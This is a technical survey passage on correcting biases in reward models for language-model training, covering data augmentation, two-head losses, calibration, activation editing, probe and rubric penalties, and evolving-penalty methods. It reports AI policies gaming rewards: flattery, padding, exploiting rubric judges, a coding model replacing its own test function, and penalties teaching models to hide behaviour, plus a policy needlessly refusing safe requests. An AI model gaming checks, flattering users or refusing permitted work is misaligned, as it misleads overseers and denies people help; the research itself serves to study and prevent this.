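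A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so in principle it can learn a different value for a feature on each prompt. Developers can repair the model by changing its training comparisons, output layer, training loss, final scores or internal activations. Only new comparisons add information about which answers are better. The other repairs weaken a feature's influence on the score, usually in the same way on every prompt, so they share some of the limits of a fixed penalty.

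### New training pairs

Rebalancing existing data has worked poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, deleting every pair that contained lists or bold text removed the format bias but lowered accuracy by several points. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data by length, among other changes. According to *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), these changes either made the reward model less accurate or left much of its correlation with length intact.

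Developers can instead write new pairs that separate quality from style. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the winner.
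3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so they label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tie with a score gap of Δ, the loss is −½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is smallest when the gap is zero. Tied answers still differ in length, formatting and tone, so the reward model learns not to reward those features when the content is irrelevant. The developer does not have to name the biases in advance, but the method is indirect because it relies on this training generalizing to answers that do address the question.

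On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, a 9-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.1% with ordinary training. The average was 83.5% with RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method, and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety comparisons, where it scored 84.1% against RRM's 73.1%. Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat comparisons, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%.

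Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection and had GPT-4 compare the selected responses. At N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 14%, with ties in the rest. At N = 32, it preferred Crome's choice in 45% and the ordinary model's in 22%. Stronger selection made the two reward models disagree more often, but Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one. Policy training can optimize against a reward model much more strongly than best-of-32 selection does, so this result is weak evidence about long training runs.

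### Separate outputs for quality and length

*ODIN* keeps the original comparisons and splits the score into a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L:

1. Give the reward model two output layers, or heads, with weights W_Q and W_L. Both read the same internal features.
2. Fit the labels with the sum of the two scores. The usual loss becomes −log σ(r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen) − r_Q(rejected) − r_L(rejected)).
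3. Add the term |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.
4. Add the term |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two sets of weights are perpendicular. Normalizing the weights prevents the model from satisfying this by shrinking one set to nothing.
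5. Discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

The length head matters during training because the labels favor longer answers. A reward model with only one score would have to use length to fit them. With two heads, the length head fits that part of the preference, which leaves the quality head freer to learn from content.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this on human-ranked conversations in which people chose the longer answer 66% of the time. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The last column of the table follows from the two accuracy figures and the 66% share.

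| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Pairs in which the longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

Although its scores had almost no overall correlation with length, the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, more often than people chose it. ODIN measures correlation across responses to different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses, so the added loss never directly compares the lengths of two answers to the same prompt. This may explain why the longer answer still scored higher so often.

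The repair still improved the policies. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model under many settings and compared policies with the same average response length, so that a judge's own length bias would not decide the result. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the best policies trained with ODIN above the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was combined with length penalties, clipped rewards and a larger tuning budget. Eight college students who rated answers of matched length also preferred ODIN's.

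### Losses that hide a feature

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. A reward model could favor medium-length answers over both short and long ones and still show no correlation between reward and length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts responses into bins by length and penalizes any difference between the bins' reward distributions. It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect differences in a distribution's shape as well as its average. A variant applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so chosen responses can still score higher than rejected ones if the chosen ones tend to be longer.

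To test the method on flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to a small dataset. It opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced that to 62.64% and the variant to 19.78%. Because the user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, the test measured dependence on a stock phrase rather than whether the policy endorses mistakes.

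The stricter variant can also destroy useful information. In a test where a policy classified movie reviews as positive or negative, average accuracy on reviews that mentioned a biased topic was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 58% with the stricter variant, and 88% with the basic penalty. On restaurant reviews, both the stricter variant and the basic penalty improved accuracy, so a developer would have to test both on each task.

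Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier against the reward model. The classifier takes the difference between the reward model's internal states for two responses and predicts a feature of the pair, such as which response is longer or which one flatters. Each training step first improves the classifier, then updates the reward model to fit the human labels while making the classifier's predictions less informative. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for the feature's true label minus its average for labels drawn from other pairs in the batch. This estimates an upper bound on mutual information, a measure of how much the internal states reveal about the feature. Unlike ODIN's correlation penalty, this one compares two responses to the same prompt.

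The method almost eliminated a planted format bias. An ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89% of otherwise identical pairs and lists in 92.5%. The new loss reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52%. Accuracy on hard chat comparisons was 80.1%, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's figures match those Zhang and colleagues published earlier, so part of the accuracy gain may come from a different training setup.

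Natural length bias was harder to remove. The correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality. The chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), yet the ordinary reward model still scored longer responses higher on the benchmark. A reward model can therefore favor longer responses even when the average lengths in its training data suggest it won't.

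### Calibrating scores after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. They treat each score as the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length(x)).

The correction takes three steps:

1. Score a large set of responses and record their lengths.
2. Fit a smooth curve r̂(length) to the scores. The fitting method, locally weighted regression, draws a short line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight.
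3. Subtract the curve's value from each score.

The corrected gap between two responses is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(length₁) − r̂(length₂)].

This is in effect a length penalty whose size and shape are fitted to the data. Unlike a constant penalty per token, it can correct a bias that weakens as answers get longer, because its slope can change with length. Calibration needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

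Across 33 reward models, calibration combined with a small fixed penalty raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, and the worst loss was about one point. Calibration alone reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21. Calibrating for headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points.

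In policy training, a fixed penalty gave most of the improvement that calibration did. Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization, then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. A Llama model won 41.0% of comparisons with the original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with calibration. For a Gemma model, the figures were 62.8%, 67.5% and 69.5%. Calibration beat the fixed penalty by about two percentage points in each case, and it doesn't require finding a new weight for every reward model.

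### When better answers are longer

Calibration assumes that true quality does not depend on length, so it attributes the whole upward slope of the curve to bias. If longer answers do tend to be better, calibration also removes reward they deserve.

In the earlier example with normal distributions, quality q and length L have a correlation of 0.5, and the reward model's score is q + 0.5L. The ideal repair would subtract 0.5L. But the average score rises by one point for each standard deviation of length, half because of the bias and half because longer answers tend to be better. Calibration therefore subtracts L, which leaves q − 0.5L. The repaired reward is biased against length as strongly as the original was biased toward it. At a KL divergence of 2, the policy gains 1.73 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.89 without any repair and 2.00 with the ideal repair.

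Other corrections that aim for zero correlation between reward and length run a similar risk. The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the slope reflects quality. That requires comparisons in which length varies while quality stays fixed, or the reverse.

### What five recent reward models still get wrong

*One Bias After Another* makes such comparisons for five public reward models, four of them recent and strong and one older and based on DeBERTa. Its test for length bias uses grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each problem has a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose version of that answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

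| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct answer | Accuracy with verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
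| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it seemed accurate when the right answer was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and the models now often choose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. This lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points.

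This overcorrection depends on the type of prompt. On the varied responses in RewardBench2, a newer benchmark, the same four models' scores still rose with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). A reward model can therefore penalize a long math solution even if its scores generally favor longer responses, which a single figure for its length bias would not show.

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. They usually preferred the unhedged version even when both versions gave the same wrong answer, where doubt would be most useful. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

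The agreement test used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors. The reward models favored the user's suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. The DeBERTa model agreed slightly more often with wrong suggestions than with right ones.

All five models also scored answers differently depending on where they appeared in a list of options, and their scores correlated weakly with the writing styles of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one pair of models.

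### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model by editing its internal state just before the output layer. The method assumes that a feature such as hedging corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of internal states.

1. Write contrasting responses. For hedging, these are the same answers with and without the opening phrase.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the internal state h at the last token of each.
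3. Subtract the average state without the feature from the average state with it, then scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
4. For each new response, replace h with h − α · (p · h) · p and compute the score as usual. Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely.

If the output layer is linear, with weights w, removing the direction p subtracts α · (p · h) · (w · p) from the score. The term p · h measures how much of the feature the response has, and w · p is how much each unit of the feature adds to the score. Removing a direction is therefore a learned penalty whose weight comes from the reward model itself. If the reward model penalizes a feature, w · p is negative and the correction raises the score, so the same procedure works whether the model rewards verbosity or penalizes it.

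On the math questions, removing the bias raised the AllenAI model's accuracy with verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. Their accuracy with concise answers barely changed. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to guessing, because it had relied on length and had not learned to judge quality, which removing a bias cannot fix.

For hedging, the average accuracy loss fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The repaired models also became more sensitive to whether an answer was right. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct answer to the hedged one almost every time. After the repair, it preferred the direct answer in 65% of cases where it could identify the right answer and 34% where it could not. This is much better for uncertain questions, but the model now prefers the hedged version about a third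 of the time even when it can identify the right answer.

The best strength of removal varied between models. In a related test, the researchers added a confidence label (low, medium or high) to each correct answer and measured how well the label with the highest reward correlated with the reward model's own accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

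Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before the length repair and 69.3% after it. Most of the loss came from the DeBERTa and AllenAI models, which each fell by about two points. The researchers ruled out a drop of more than five points, but five points is about the spread among the top five models on that benchmark.

### Selection among answers to one prompt

Best-of-N sampling and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so a correlation between reward and length matters most within each prompt. *One Bias After Another* tested both direction removal and Huang and colleagues' calibration on 64 generated answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average strength of the within-prompt correlation was 0.10 without correction, 0.04 with direction removal, and about 0.12 with calibration.

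Calibration had worked by its own measure, cutting the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But a curve fitted to answers from many prompts mixes differences between prompts, some of which get longer and higher-scoring answers, with differences in length among answers to the same prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, subtracting that curve changed the within-prompt correlation from +0.09 to −0.23. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that standard tests can miss failures of published length corrections.

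On math problems, direction removal reduced the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points. For modern reward models, direction removal made selection less dependent on length but not noticeably more accurate.

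The length direction may not transfer well between tasks. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from math problems.

### Why agreement resists the same repair

Removing an "agreement" direction had mixed results. On one set of reasoning questions, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But correct suggestions from the user also led the reward model to the right answer less often, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on math questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate at which correct suggestions led to the right answer fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

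The researchers then tested whether the reward models' internal states distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. They trained a linear classifier and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 for hedged and direct answers, depending on the reward model, but only 0.49 to 0.77 for agreement with wrong and right suggestions. If a reward model represents both kinds of agreement similarly, a linear repair can do little to separate them.

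Retraining has an advantage here because it can teach the reward model to favor agreement only when the user is right. A developer could collect pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, then label the correction as better when the user is wrong and the agreement as better when the user is right. The labels have to come from annotators who know which claims are true. Correcting a length bias may require similar pairs.

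### The cost of changing the reward model

New comparisons are the most expensive part of a repair. *ODIN* describes a direct approach, which is to repeatedly collect human judgments of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. This can find biases as the policy starts to exploit them, but it is costly and works only if the new judgments are good. Having a language model write the pairs is cheaper, though their quality depends on the model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a smaller open model in a version of Crome that compares answers directly, RewardBench accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

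A repair can also change the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by it. Removing several directions at once cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 points to 5.5. With the same KL weight, a policy trained on the repaired scores would face roughly half the optimization pressure, unless the algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO usually does. Some of the apparent reduction in bias could then come from weaker training. A fair comparison would adjust the KL weight or match the policies' KL divergence.

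Repairing the reward model does not repair a policy that has already trained against it, and further training from that policy may not be enough. If the policy now flatters the user in every response, GRPO has no unflattering response to reinforce, even with a perfect reward model. The developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the run, even if the repair took only seconds.

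## Penalties applied by classifiers, probes and language-model judges

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged, use a separate detector to find the unwanted behavior, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the detector finds it. The detector may be a classifier trained on labeled examples, a probe that reads a model's internal activations, or a language model that answers questions about the response. Developers can change a detector during a training run, which is much harder with a reward model. But the policy can then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

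### What a counter cannot measure

A program can count tokens and bullet points, but it can't count flattery, because the same words can be flattery or accurate feedback. "That's a strong plan" is flattery only if the plan is bad. Agreement is even harder to assess, because the detector has to identify the user's claim and determine both whether the response endorses it and whether it is true.

A program can search for a stock phrase only if someone knows which phrase to search for. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the share of a counselor model's replies that began with "Okay" gradually rose during training from almost none to about 60%. A model trained to write stories ended up using "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. Neither word is a flaw in a single response,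 and few developers would think to ban them in advance. Other habits, such as asking several questions at once, have no fixed wording to search for.

The detector's verdict usually enters the reward as a subtraction:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · d(x, y),

where d is the detector's output and λ is the penalty weight. The output may be a yes-or-no verdict, a probability or an unbounded score, and a developer who penalizes several behaviors adds up their terms. The exact penalty on agreement derived earlier takes this form, but it assumes that d is always right.

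### How detector errors let a bias through

Suppose flattery raises the reward model's score by 0.3 points, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 points whenever a detector flags it. If the detector catches obvious flattery 90% of the time, the average effect on the reward is 0.3 − 0.9 · 0.5 = −0.15. If the policy rewords the flattery so that the detector catches it only 40% of the time, the average effect becomes 0.3 − 0.4 · 0.5 = +0.10, so training favors the reworded flattery. With these numbers, the penalty deters flattery only if the detector catches more than 60% of it.

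The averages can understate the leakage. If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same response, the policy can learn to produce the flattering responses that the detector misses, which keep the full 0.3 points. The table shows how much the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery, compared with plain responses that earn nothing extra.

| Flattery | Share caught | Average change in reward | Odds at β = 0.5 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
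|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | −0.15 | × 0.79 | × 2.1 |
| Reworded | 40% | +0.10 | × 1.4 | × 12 |

Under weak optimization, the penalty makes obvious flattery rarer. Under stronger optimization, at β = 0.1, the odds of obvious flattery double even though its average reward is negative, because the tenth that goes undetected becomes about 20 times as likely. Raising the penalty barely helps, since even an infinite penalty would leave the odds at 2.0 times their starting value. Catching 99% of cases instead of 90% would cut the odds to a third of their starting value.

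A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the responses that give deserved praise, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the average reward for those responses by 0.05, and a penalty of 2 lowers it by 0.2. The policy may then stop praising good work.

### A probe for sycophancy

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an early learned penalty on sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman used about 400 labeled examples to train a linear probe on the reward model's internal activations to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. The probe's output is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for the rest. They multiplied this output by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward, choosing the weight so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did across 32 responses to the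 same request.

In the test, a language model commented on poems that the user said they liked, said they disliked, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged how often each stated opinion led to a more positive comment than no opinion did, and the gap between the two rates measured sycophancy. The researchers used best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. With UltraRM, a public 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew as N increased under the original reward but shrank under the penalized one.

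With another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank even without the penalty, and the penalty made it shrink faster. Unlike direction removal, a probe penalty has its own weight, so it can penalize sycophancy even where the reward model does not favor it. This also makes overcorrection easier.

A probe trained only on questions of opinion learned to penalize any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions about whether a movie review was positive or negative, and labeled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They kept only reviews that a related model could classify correctly on its own, because they define sycophancy as agreeing with something the model knows is false.

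The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. Only the movie reviews, about a quarter of the examples, directly test whether a probe can separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, so a probe could score fairly well without doing so reliably. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict *One Bias After Another*, in which linear classifiers often separated the two poorly.

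Best-of-N sampling is also an easy test, because no model learns to exploit the probe's errors and the KL divergence at N = 32 is at most about 2.5 nats. One of the probe's four training sets consisted of comments on poems, as the test did, though the poems were different.

### Written rules scored by a language model

OpenAI took a different approach to correcting how its models refuse requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a written policy into a penalty in four steps:

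1. Break the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user.
2. Have a language model, the grader, estimate the probability that each statement is true.
3. Generate four responses to each prompt with a known ranking. For a request that the model should refuse, these are a good refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. Fit a weight for each statement so that the total reward reproduces the ranking.
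4. During training, add the weighted sum to the ordinary reward model's score.

For each pair of responses, the fitting step minimizes max(0, 1 − (R_better − R_worse)), where R is the total reward. Suppose the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 0.4 points above a polite one that is otherwise identical. The loss is zero when the weight on "judgmental" is −1.4 or lower. A larger bias in the reward model would produce a larger penalty, which avoids much of the hand-tuning that fixed penalties need. But the weights are fitted before training and do not change as the policy changes.

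The researchers compared this method with a reward model trained only for helpfulness and with one also trained on human safety labels. Team members rated the trained policies' responses without knowing which policy had produced each one. The last column combines the other two into a single score.

| Reward | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
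| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human labels overcorrected and refused 15% of safe requests. The policy from a first attempt had refused every safe request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which annotators had ranked a needless refusal low. With written rules, a developer can state that needless refusals are bad instead of hoping that the comparisons cover the case.

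The method depends heavily on the grader. The grader's average accuracy on the statements rose with model size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 68%, 75% and 94%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the grader is a fixed language model, so the policy can exploit any of its systematic mistakes throughout training.

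An apology or a judgmental remark is easier to recognize than undeserved agreement. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that rule-based rewards need clear rules and are harder to apply to subjective tasks.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Researchers have since extended this idea from penalties to the whole reward. A rubric is a checklist written for a particular prompt, with a weight for each criterion. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Several studies from 2026 found that policies learn to exploit rubrics too. Detector penalties may be vulnerable as well, because they rely on the same kind of judge.

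In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained policies on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria a policy had just begun to receive credit for and counted how many of these credits three stronger models unanimously rejected.

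With the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds. Both judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left the required claim unstated, or merely mentioned a related topic.

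A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still favor a worse answer. On medical questions, the strong models preferred the trained policy to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07 points, while its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things a response should contain and under 9% to errors or things it should avoid. A rubric like this rewards added material and does little to discourage padding, overconfidence or flattery.

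Adding more deductions may not be enough, because a policy can earn the points back elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a rubric whose points were added together. The model's score on criteria written for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria from physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

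General corrections did not solve this. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score, and a higher KL weight restored it only when the model had stopped learning. Grouping the same criteria, and giving a response credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost score.

The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Extra points can offset a deduction, but nothing else in the group can restore canceled credit. This change raised the main rubric score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

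Fixed criteria also give the policy a stable target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, the score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of ordinary training, and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were dropped. The peaks were 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better result than running either version to the end. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

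In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge's reward to study how policies find them. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response praised itself, used certain words, contained a blessing or followed a certain format. Policies exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, and did so sooner when the rewarded behavior already tended to occur in good responses. The researchers suspect that policies didn't exploit the other two bonuses because the behavior was rare to begin with, which fits the covariance rule. On health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

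### Penalizing or discarding flagged responses

A developer who doesn't want to set a penalty weight can discard flagged responses before each update. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark published on the forum LessWrong, compared this with penalties, using three training runs for each setup. The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on programming problems. A flaw in the environment let it replace the function that tested its code. The model almost never cheated before training, but after training with no correction it cheated on 79% of test problems.

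With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either correction also programmed better than models trained without the flaw. Discarding was slightly less effective because the model still received full reward for correct solutions that also tried to replace the test. It therefore kept trying to replace the test, which led to some cheating.

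The benchmark then used imperfect detectors: the perfect one with some verdicts flipped at random, a linear probe, and a language-model judge. Penalties generally prevented cheating better than discarding did, but they damaged programming ability more. After adjustment for detector accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding than with penalties. When a detector wrongly flags a good example, a penalty trains the model to avoid it, whereas discarding only removes it from training.

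A detector's overall accuracy did not predict how well it prevented cheating. Penalties from the probe, which was right about 80% of the time during training, eliminated cheating. Penalties from a detector with 90% accuracy and random errors left an average cheating rate of 15%, because one of its three runs failed. The language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of cheating. Its penalties still gave some protection, though they clearly reduced programming ability. Two of its three runs with discarding instead of penalties ended in cheating.

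The failed run with the 90% detector follows the same arithmetic as the flattery example. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and a correct answer earned another 3. Cheating earned 3.5 points if undetected and 0.5 if caught, for an average of 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8, which is more than an honest wrong answer earned. On most hard problems the realistic alternative to cheating was a wrong answer, so training reinforced cheating despite the penalty. A penalty above 3/0.9, or about 3.33, would have made cheating worse than failing, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers flagged by mistake.

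Discarding flagged responses can fail when the detector flags most of a batch, because the few cheating responses it misses then make up a large part of what remains and can dominate the update. Penalties can also teach a model to hide the penalized behavior rather than stop it.

These experiments are more informative about detectors than about flattery. Cheating on a test is clearly defined and a program can verify it, so the researchers could measure every detector error, whereas flattery comes in degrees and has no perfect detector to compare against. The results also varied a lot between runs, and each failure described here appeared in only one or two runs.

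### Writing new penalties during training

All of these detectors look for something that a developer has already named. Baldo and colleagues use a language model to find the behaviors as well. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary reward model as the main source of reward and maintains a changing list of penalties:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses. It also sees their reward model scores and whether each one scored above or below the average for its prompt.
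2. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses that the reward model seems to encourage, and describes each as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A second check rejects rules that overlap with existing ones, and at most one new rule joins the list.
4. A smaller language model checks every response against the whole list. Each rule that a response breaks costs it 0.5 points.
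5. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled responses breaks it.

The search for new rules runs in the background, so it does not hold up training.

The method was tested on two tasks with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 200 steps. The counseling task used a private reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the benchmark was MindEval, in which a judge rates simulated therapy conversations from 1 to 6. The fiction task used a public reward model and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which gives scores from 0 to 100. The table's last column is an average over the final quarter of training.

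| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and fell. With penalties, the final benchmark scores were higher than those of the best checkpoints trained without them, so early stopping alone would not have matched these results. The penalties did not entirely prevent the decline, since both final scores were slightly below their peaks.

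The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have biased the scores toward its own preferences. For counseling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Late in training, the advantage was 0.45 points with the original judge and 0.46 and 0.64 with the others. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, although each counseling result comes from a single training run.

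The method found 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for fiction. Counseling replies asked several questions at once, repeated the patient's words at length or offered a menu of options. Stories added needless epilogues or had villains change their minds after one short speech. By the end of ordinary training, more than 90% of counseling replies broke at least one rule, and the average reply broke more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The same judge had enforced these rules during training, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence of improvement than these counts. On MindEval, the score for natural, unformulaic communication rose the most, from 2.52 to 3.66.

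Some habits spread to private reasoning, which the reward model never scored directly. Without penalties, the share of fiction responses whose reasoning named the online forum that the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

Letting the reward model see more of the conversation did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could in principle detect repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell without penalties, but it stayed high with them. Several rules from this experiment target flattery, including unearned praise and exaggerated compliments on the patient's insight.

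Like other penalties, these discourage a habit without ruling it out. The most common habits became rarer but did not disappear, and their rules stayed on the list until the end. A habit can also return after its rule is removed. In the fiction experiment, a rule against excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45.

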